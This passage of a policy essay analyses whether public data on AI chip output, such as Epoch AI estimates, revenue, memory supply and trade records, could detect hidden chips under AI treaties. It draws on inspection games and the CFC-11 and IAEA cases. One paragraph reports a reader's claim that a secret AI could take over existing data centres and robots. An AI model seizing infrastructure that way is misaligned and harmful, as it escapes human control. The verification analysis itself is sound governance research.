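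The larger problem is that Epoch AI took the 20.2 million total from its sales model, not from a count of what buyers own. It divided most of the total among the large buyers according to their estimated share of Nvidia's revenue, and put the remainder in "Other". If Nvidia had made 2 million H100e and kept them out of its accounts, they would be missing from both the total and the remainder. The million is therefore a rough guess at how many known chips have unknown owners, and puts no limit on undeclared production. The total is also uncertain by more than a million. Epoch AI has elsewhere put it at about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, although part of the difference may come from what each figure includes.

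Adding up the estimates for each owner doesn't average out an error in the total, because the same error affects all of them. Epoch AI similarly notes that two companies' intervals can overlap just because both depend on the same uncertain number of Nvidia chips.

Better evidence exists for a few owners. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reported 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity a year later. From these figures and an assumed mix of chips, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval of 758,000 to 805,000. At typical rental prices, Epoch's estimates imply revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. A separate calculation, based on the computing power per megawatt at an OpenAI data centre in Texas, gives 734,000.

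Epoch AI also estimates xAI's 550,000 H100e from the capacity of its data centres. But xAI and CoreWeave together hold less than 7 per cent of the 20.2 million H100e, and the CoreWeave estimate still takes its mix of chips from Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI has also identified individual large data centres that together house 15 per cent of the total. A count based on data centres would have to cover most of the other buyers before it could test a producer's declaration. Extrapolating from a few sites can go badly wrong, as it did in the large overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

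Customs records may eventually provide a more independent check. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a database that combines them with estimates of domestic production. Using it, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. However, these figures are shares, and checking a declaration of production requires the total.

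### One large diversion or many small ones

Quarterly estimates help an analyst most when a producer hides many chips at once. Suppose a producer declares 250,000 chips a quarter for three years, or 3 million in total, and each quarterly estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, or 25,000 chips. The producer also makes 150,000 undeclared chips, 5 per cent of the declared total.

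If the producer makes all 150,000 undeclared chips in one quarter, the gap that quarter is six standard errors. Testing each quarter separately would almost always detect it, even with the threshold set high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 12 quarters at 5 per cent. If the producer spreads the chips evenly, each quarter's gap is 12,500 chips, or half a standard error, and the 12 tests together have only an 18 per cent chance of detecting the undeclared production.

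A cumulative-sum test works better for the second case, a steady diversion. The analyst keeps a running total of the residuals and raises an alarm when it passes a fixed level. An honest producer's errors tend to cancel, while a steady diversion pushes the total up every quarter. In this example, an alarm level of about 155,000 chips gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the three years, and the test detects the steady diversion about half the time, usually late in the period. It is worse at detecting a sudden diversion, so an analyst would want to use both tests and set both alarm levels slightly higher.

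A constant bias removes much of this gain. If the estimates also have the 6 per cent bias from the earlier quarterly example, a violation would have to reach 657,000 chips, up from 285,000, for a test of the three-year total to catch it 95 per cent of the time. The chance of catching the 150,000 hidden chips falls from about half to 19 per cent. An analyst who ignored the bias would flag about 24 per cent of honest producers.

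The bias matters much less when the diversion is sudden, because the analyst can compare the suspicious quarter with the producer's earlier ones, which contain the same bias. This comparison does not reveal a steady diversion. If a producer has left out 5 per cent of its output since its first declaration, its residuals look just like those of an honest producer whose output the analyst always overestimates by 5 per cent. Even a sudden diversion can be hard to recognise if it coincides with a new chip, because the new price and yield may also change the bias.

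### When output doubles every year

The example above assumes constant output, but AI chip production is growing quickly. The next table shows a producer whose declared output doubles each year while the standard error of the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

| Year | Declared output | Undeclared chips caught 95% of the time | Standard error needed to keep the threshold at 329,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
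| 1 | 1 million | 329,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 million | 658,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 million | 1.32 million | 2.5% |

To keep detecting the same number of hidden chips, analysts would have to halve their standard error every year. By the third year it would have to be 2.5 per cent, far below the 15 per cent error in Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Blackwell sales.

Adding up the years doesn't solve the problem, because the third year dominates the total. If each year's error is independent, the threshold for all three years is about 1.5 million chips, which is higher than the threshold for the third year alone. If the whole error is a constant bias, the threshold for all three years is 2.3 million.

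Computing power has grown faster than output does in this example. If the percentage error stays fixed, a threshold measured in H100e doubles about every nine months at the growth rate Epoch AI reports.

### A producer that knows the test

The calculations so far assume that estimation errors are random. But a producer that has read the public model can keep its undeclared production small enough to fall within the model's largest uncertainties, such as those in yield, product mix or inventory. For example, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips make up between 15 and 70 per cent of AMD's inventory by value. AMD's $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026 could therefore have included between $375 million and $1.75 billion of AI chips, valued at production cost.

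The producer can also influence the estimate itself, since many inputs come from its executives' remarks about prices, product shares and shipments. A misleading remark shifts the estimate in the direction the producer wants, so it does more damage than a random error of the same size. If the producer can lower the estimate by an amount m without anyone noticing, the threshold rises by the same amount:

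threshold with manipulation = 3.29σ + m

A plausible value for m is 1.645σ, which moves the estimate from its centre to the bottom of its 90% interval. A result there might not look suspicious, because the analyst has already said that the true figure could be that low. With this value of m, the threshold rises by 50%, to 4.94σ.

An analyst who relies too heavily on the producer's figure can weaken the test just as much. If the analyst averages an independent estimate with that figure but keeps the original error bar, a gap of 300,000 chips shrinks to 150,000. The violation again has to reach 4.94σ for a 95 per cent chance of detection. Adopting the producer's figure outright, as Epoch AI did for Trainium2, would leave no gap to test. Analysts could guard against this by publishing their estimates and intervals before they see the declaration.

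Independent estimates are especially valuable when a producer manipulates the data. In the earlier example of three independent estimates with standard errors of 20 per cent, a producer that lowers one of them by 33 percentage points lowers the average by only 11, so the threshold rises from 38 to 49 per cent of declared output. If the estimates are correlated at 0.7 and all depend on the input that the producer has distorted, the threshold rises from 59 to 92 per cent.

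Disagreement between the estimates could reveal the distortion, but not reliably. Two independent estimates with these errors often differ by 30 per cent or more. A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect the 33-point shift only about 21 per cent of the time.

### Records that have to agree

The best protection against a producer that hides its output is having many other organisations keep records of the same chips. A sale appears in the seller's revenue and the customer's spending, and the memory and packaging companies record what they supplied. Customs authorities in two countries may also record the shipment.

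Outsiders have sometimes compared such records successfully. Cambricon reported that one customer provided 79.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Press reports suggest that the customer was ByteDance and that it bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's main AI chips, or 80 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year, though it never confirmed that it did. That purchase would be about 12.5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of total Hopper sales, and analysts' estimates of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue averaged about 11 per cent.

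Conflicting records can also expose a scheme. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e, too few for any test of total output to detect. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods or recording their origin differently, so the gap shows where to look but doesn't prove smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

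The value of extra records depends on who controls them. If five records each have an independent one-in-five chance of revealing a violation, at least one will reveal it 67 per cent of the time. If one authority can make all five agree, the chance may be no better than with a single record. China and Malaysia keep their trade statistics separately, and Nvidia's suppliers and customers report to investors in several countries. A state that owned the factory, the memory maker and the data centre would leave fewer records outside its control.

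### Thresholds for each kind of violation

The table below gives the thresholds for the main kinds of violation. All are calculated from published estimates, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection, and assume that the declaration equals the central estimate. The "honest inputs" column assumes that the published intervals are correct and that the producer hasn't influenced the data. The "manipulated inputs" column assumes that the producer has moved the estimate to the bottom of its 90 per cent interval. For skewed intervals, the threshold in this second column, as a multiple of the declaration, is the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom, raised to the power of 1.5.

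The limits of each method still apply. The revenue thresholds cover only chips that the company records as sales, and the memory and packaging thresholds hold only if the analyst knows how much the legitimate but untracked buyers used. The threshold for a hidden Chinese line depends on the rival estimates of 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month, and on the assumption that all the extra wafers carry AI chips with a die yield of 40 per cent. The Huawei threshold uses Epoch AI's narrow interval, so it is probably too low.

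| Violation | Public data | Threshold with honest inputs | Threshold with manipulated inputs | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia under-reports Blackwell chips it sold in one quarter | Revenue and price | 840,000 H100e (37% of declared output) | 1.4 million H100e (61%) | Chip price |
| Google under-reports TPU v6e chips it bought in one quarter | Broadcom's revenue and estimated price | 430,000 H100e (64%) | 740,000 H100e (109%) | Product mix |
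| Any producer using the usual suppliers under-reports for a year | HBM balance | 4.9 million H100e | 7.4 million H100e | Memory price |
| Any producer using TSMC's packaging under-reports for a year | CoWoS balance | 4.1 million H100e | 6.1 million H100e | TSMC's packaging capacity |
| Huawei under-reports for a year | Analysts' chip counts | 200,000 H100e (38%) | 330,000 H100e (62%) | Number of 910Cs |
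| A customer diverts logic dies from TSMC | TSMC's revenue for that process | 29% of known sales (about 8 times Sophgo's order) | 47% (about 13 times) | Wafer price |
| A hidden line in China runs for a year | Estimates of advanced wafer capacity | 4.4 million H100e | 8.4 million H100e | China's true wafer capacity |
| Smugglers move finished chips to China | Known cases and black-market sellers | True amount 5.5 times the declared amount | 13 times | Share of smuggling that investigators find |

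## Deciding whether the threshold is low enough to deter

A high detection threshold can still deter a state if violations below the threshold would be useless to it, or if the punishment is so severe that it won't risk even a modest chance of detection. A threshold of 840,000 H100e, the lowest that the revenue method gives for Nvidia, would be low enough if it took a million hidden H100e to do harm, but almost irrelevant if 10,000 were enough.

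### How much hidden computing would matter

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in about three days. The low end of MIRI's guess at how much computing would escape strict monitoring is also 10,000 H100 equivalents.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contains the most detailed analysis of a larger secret project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, put nearly all their chips in registered data centres and let each other's auditors in. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million.

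The group's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum. That is an 80 per cent interval, equal to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e out of a world total of 200 million. The median in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and their uncertainty remains substantial, according to the post.

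The analysis also assumes much better evidence than the public has. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would find most chips by looking for giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. He estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. An outsider trying to detect 500,000 hidden H100e by estimating the world total would have to know that total to within 0.125 per cent.

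The next table compares the yardsticks with the thresholds from the previous section, assuming the inputs were reported honestly. The training times assume that all the chips work together on one run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hidden computing | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Thresholds low enough to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Low end of MIRI's guess | 3 days | None |
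| 100,000 H100e | Small covert project discussed by the AI Futures Project | 7 hours | None |
| 500,000 H100e | Covert project in *Plan A* | 1.4 hours | Huawei (one year), Google's TPU v6e (one quarter) |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median estimate for *Plan A* | 28 minutes | The same two, and Nvidia's Blackwell (one quarter) |

Even the last two rows overstate what an observer could detect. The Google and Nvidia thresholds apply only if all the missing chips come from one product in one quarter. If Nvidia left out 500,000 H100e of Blackwell chips evenly over a year, each quarter's gap would be about 5.5 per cent of declared output, and each quarterly test would have a 14 per cent chance of flagging it. The thresholds also date from 2025, when the world had about a ninth of the computing that *Plan A* assumes. Smugglers may already have moved more than the covert project would need, since Epoch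 AI's median estimate for China is 660,000 H100e.

### Why compute has no significant quantity

The IAEA could set its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. Computing has no such minimum, since a project with a tenth of the chips can train the same model in roughly ten times as long, provided the chips have enough memory and the delay is acceptable.

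The computing power needed for a given result also falls as researchers find more efficient methods. If it halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100e today would need about 3,100 in five years. A treaty that defined a significant quantity in H100e would have to keep lowering it, while growth in chip production raised the detection threshold.

How much a hidden stock of chips matters also depends on what everyone else has. In a discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under *Plan A*, where the legal projects keep growing. After a long shutdown that had dismantled the chip industry, the same project might come within a few years of automating AI research. One reader argued the reverse, that a secret AI would be more dangerous under *Plan A* because it could take over the data centres and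 robots already there, while in a world with little computing and few robots it would have little to work with.

The significant quantity also depends on how long a covert project lasts. The same reader thought that most GPUs break after about five years, which would cripple a covert project that couldn't replace them. If so, a project using chips diverted before an agreement would need a hidden source of new ones to last much longer than that. Keeping 100,000 H100e running would take only about 20,000 new ones a year, a tenth of the lowest threshold in the previous section.

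Any official figure would therefore be a political choice about how much risk to accept and for how long. A strict limit on training would imply a figure near 10,000 H100e or lower. Under the reasoning behind *Plan A*, hundreds of thousands would be tolerable. A reply written for the project in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that such a project would develop AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

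### When cheating pays

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may want to break a legal obligation. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally persuades the other party to obey. The model treats a violation as a deliberate choice, so analysts can use it to study how a state would respond to a given chance of detection.

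In the simplest version, a state gains G by cheating, the observer detects the violation with probability p, and detection costs the state a penalty P. Cheating pays if:

G > p × P

The same rule appears in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verifying AI agreements. The post takes it from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied adversaries that want to cheat but also want to avoid being caught.

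Suppose a state values its hidden chips at $10 billion. The table shows how large the penalty must be for the state to expect a net loss from cheating. "Penalty" includes everything the state would lose, such as trade, technology and the benefits of the agreement.

| Chance of detection | State keeps the gain even if caught | State loses the gain if caught | Honest states that are flagged pay the penalty too |
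|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 billion | $190 billion | No penalty is enough |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $22 billion |
| 95% | $10.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $11 billion |

The first two columns of penalties show how much late detection raises the penalty needed to deter a state. If outsiders discover the chips before the state has used them, the state loses its gain and also pays the penalty. At a 95 per cent chance of detection, timely discovery cuts the required penalty from $10.5 billion to about $500 million.

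The last column assumes a 5 per cent false alarm rate and no way for a wrongly accused state to prove its innocence. A state that complies then still faces a 5 per cent risk of punishment, so only the extra risk from cheating deters it. If the chance of detecting a violation is also 5 per cent, cheating adds no risk. This is nearly the case when a test of total output is used to detect very small violations, because it flags a producer that hides very little about as often as an honest one.

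A state can also choose how much to hide. Take the producer that declares one million chips, checked by an estimate with a 90% interval of ±15 per cent. Suppose every alarm leads to an inspection that always determines whether chips were hidden, and the penalty is four times the value of the hidden chips. The most profitable choice is then to hide about 50,000 chips, with a 14 per cent chance of detection and an expected profit, after penalties, equal to the value of about 23,000 chips. Raising the penalty to ten times the value reduces the most profitable amount to about 17,000 chips. A penalty of 20 times the value would make any violation unprofitable, because the test flags every producer at least 5 per cent of the time. These results depend on the assumed penalties, but they show that a state has no reason to hide the 300,000 chips at which detection becomes nearly certain.

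The calculation so far assumes that the state knows p. In practice it may doubt that observers are as good or as bad as they claim, and this doubt helps weak observers much more than it hurts strong ones. Suppose the state thinks its chance of being detected is 5 per cent, but allows a one-in-five chance that someone has a source that would raise the figure to 95 per cent. Its average chance of detection is then 23 per cent, and the penalty needed to deter a $10 billion gain drops from $200 billion to about $43 billion. If the state instead expects 95 per cent but allows a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 5 per cent, the average is 77 per cent and the penalty rises only from $10.5 billion to $13 billion.

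Relying on public data loses some of that advantage, since anyone can read the model and its error bars. Worse, the producer knows its true output. If it sees an unbiased estimate before it files its declaration, it can declare just under 150,000 chips less than the estimate, hiding about 150,000 chips a year on average without ever triggering the alarm. Analysts should therefore still fix their estimates before they see the declaration, but keep them sealed until the producer has filed it. They could, for example, deposit a copy with a third party.

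The alarm rule should be public, however. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) finds that an inspector can gain by publicly committing to a strategy. Without a commitment, a government that trusts its rival will be tempted to ignore an alarm to avoid the diplomatic strain of pursuing it. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to comply.

### CFC-11, a banned gas found in the air

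Outsiders have caught undeclared production of a banned product at least once. The product was CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. They report their output to the treaty's secretariat, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues had been measuring CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, while sunlight slowly breaks it down in the upper atmosphere. The concentration therefore falls each year by the amount destroyed minus the amount emitted, so scientists can work out emissions from how fast it falls. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published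 in May 2018, Montzka's team reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012.

Scientists estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. Two other observations also indicated higher emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 concentrations had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases. Faster leakage from old foam seemed an unlikely explanation, so the scientists suspected new, unreported production.

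The global estimate was less precise than this success might suggest. If the ±5,000 tonnes is one standard error, the standard test raises an alarm at about 8,200 tonnes, and its threshold for detecting an increase 95 per cent of the time is about 16,500. That threshold is roughly 30 per cent of earlier emissions, a similar proportion to the threshold for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The increase of 13,000 tonnes was large enough to set off the alarm but too small for the test to catch reliably. In more detailed models, changes in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise. An increase half as large would have had only about a 37 per cent chance of triggering the alarm.

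Finding the source required other evidence. In June and July 2018, The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were openly using CFC-11. The group's report, *Blowing It*, named 18 companies in ten provinces. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which receive air from eastern China. They combined these measurements with wind models and found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard error of 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The eastern Chinese increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, but there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

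China inspected foam makers and chemical plants and closed illegal production sites. The amounts its authorities reported seizing were far too small to explain the atmospheric data, but a second study by Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. No sanction against China followed. Illegal production had lasted about six years. The prospect of detection had not deterred it, though exposure helped to end it. The makers appear to have been businesses looking for a cheaper chemical, so the Chinese government had reason to stop them. It would not have that reason if the production were its own.

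Chip estimates lack several things that made this case work. CFC-11 lasts for about half a century and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a factory can't keep its emissions away from the instruments. Laboratories calibrate those instruments with reference gases, and separate networks compare their results. Measurements of the air in Hawaii don't depend on the producer's accounts, which may be false. An estimate of Nvidia's output, by contrast, starts from Nvidia's own accounts, and a finished AI chip emits nothing that a distant instrument could measure.

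The declared output of CFC-11 was also close to zero, so almost any new production was a violation, whereas undeclared AI chips would add to the millions made legally. The two cases would be more alike under a total ban on AI chips, but analysts would still lack a physical trace of production.

Even with a physical trace, production was hard to estimate because much of the new gas stayed inside the foam, so emissions were only a fraction of output. An expert panel advising the treaty's members estimated that it would have taken 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year to explain the increase. Scientists noticed the new production because emissions changed. If the illegal factories had run at a constant rate since the ban took effect, they would have been much harder to detect, because nobody knew precisely how much gas was leaking from old foam and that leakage could have hidden their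 emissions.

### What nuclear inspectors missed before 1991

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on checking that declared nuclear material was still where states said it was. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings they had not been visiting.

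Checks on a known chip company can't reveal a hidden production line, just as better accounting for declared nuclear fuel can't reveal a secret plant that uses none of it. A state that can choose how to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a 95 per cent chance of catching under-reporting deters little if a hidden line has only a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The hidden line costs more to build, however, which reduces the gain from cheating and restores some deterrence.

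The IAEA responded by giving inspectors wider access and using more outside information, including satellite images and environmental samples. An early success came in North Korea in 1992. The country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors then asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing, and the refusal prevented the IAEA from finding out.

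### Whether public evidence could deter

Public evidence deters partly because so many people can examine it. A government can keep its intelligence service quiet to protect a negotiation, but it can't easily silence every journalist, research group and foreign ministry. Detailed records can also expose very small quantities. C4ADS (2026), the group that published the smuggling-route study described earlier, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, bundled into larger contracts, between July 2025 and January 2026.

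The chance of exposure also grows with time. If a covert project has a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within ten years is 65 per cent. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the reader who worried less about covert projects put the chance that espionage would uncover one above 70 per cent, but that figure is a personal guess and concerns intelligence services more than public data. A project may have to stay hidden for a long time, since Alexander reports the group's calculation that one with the hidden 1.5 per cent of computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

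Old records stay available during that time. Analysts can return to a company's accounts when a price becomes known, compare them with a supplier's records, or take apart a chip that reaches the second-hand market. A state deciding whether to cheat in 2027 can't know what someone will be able to infer from the same data in 2035. This, like the possible secret source in the earlier example, raises the average chance of detection when current methods are weak. The effect is smaller if the officials who decide expect to be out of office by then, or if the state will already have what it wanted.

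An alarm is also more useful if it only has to start an inspection, because honest producers who are wrongly flagged then face an inspection instead of a penalty. Suppose the public test has a 50 per cent chance of flagging a producer that hides 150,000 chips, and an inspection then has a 90 per cent chance of proving it. The chance of catching the producer is 45 per cent. If 2 per cent of declarations are false and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones, 1,000 declarations would lead to about 59 inspections, of which nine would find a violation. An inspectorate may be able to accept six or seven inspections for each violation found, but alarms that are wrong this often are a poor basis for sanctions.

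The inspectors would have to know where to go, though, and a gap in the world's memory supply may not reveal a location the way a gap in one company's revenue identifies that company. The state concerned would also have to admit them. It could plausibly blame the gap on unsold stock, a wrong price, or a different definition of a chip, and could cite whichever published estimate came closest to its declaration. Other governments might accept the excuse because they did not want a dispute. If the test detects a violation half the time but governments act on only one alarm in five, the state's chance of punishment is 10 per cent. Deterring a $10 billion gain would then take a penalty of $100 billion, whereas $20 billion would be enough if governments acted on every alarm.

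A severe penalty doesn't solve this problem if nobody believes it will be used. *Plan A* includes one of the most severe penalties proposed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, each side could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. It might use remote kill switches, or the centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. A government might do that after finding a secret data centre, but it is very unlikely to do so over an estimate of chip sales that was 20 per cent higher than the declared figure.

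*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the *Plan A* scenario, objects that the scenario describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but includes no decision procedures. This omission would matter even more for public estimates, which are much more ambiguous than an auditor's count. Unless states agree beforehand how large a gap between declared and estimated production entitles them to an inspection, they will argue about the rule and the evidence at the same time.

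False accusations also weaken later ones that are true. The accused state could point to past mistakes, such as the overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and governments that had supported a false accusation would be slower to support a new one.

The size of the gain is also disputed. According to a passage quoted in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a covert project in the scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win, so it would not be worth attempting. A reader replied that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, and that China could sign the agreement, cheat and benefit even if its secret project failed. The reader is right about the gain, but if China valued the slowdown, it would also risk losing it by cheating, since the agreement could collapse if the violation were discovered. How much that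 risk would deter China depends on whether the United States would abandon the agreement over one violation or prefer to keep an imperfect deal.

Detection is more likely to come too late when the prohibited act is quick. If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a project with 10,000 hidden H100e can break the ban in three days, and annual accounts will arrive long after the model is finished. Evidence that takes two or three years to emerge can still be in time if the danger comes from a decade of secret research. The same public data could therefore support an agreement like *Plan A* while doing almost nothing to protect a strict ban on training.
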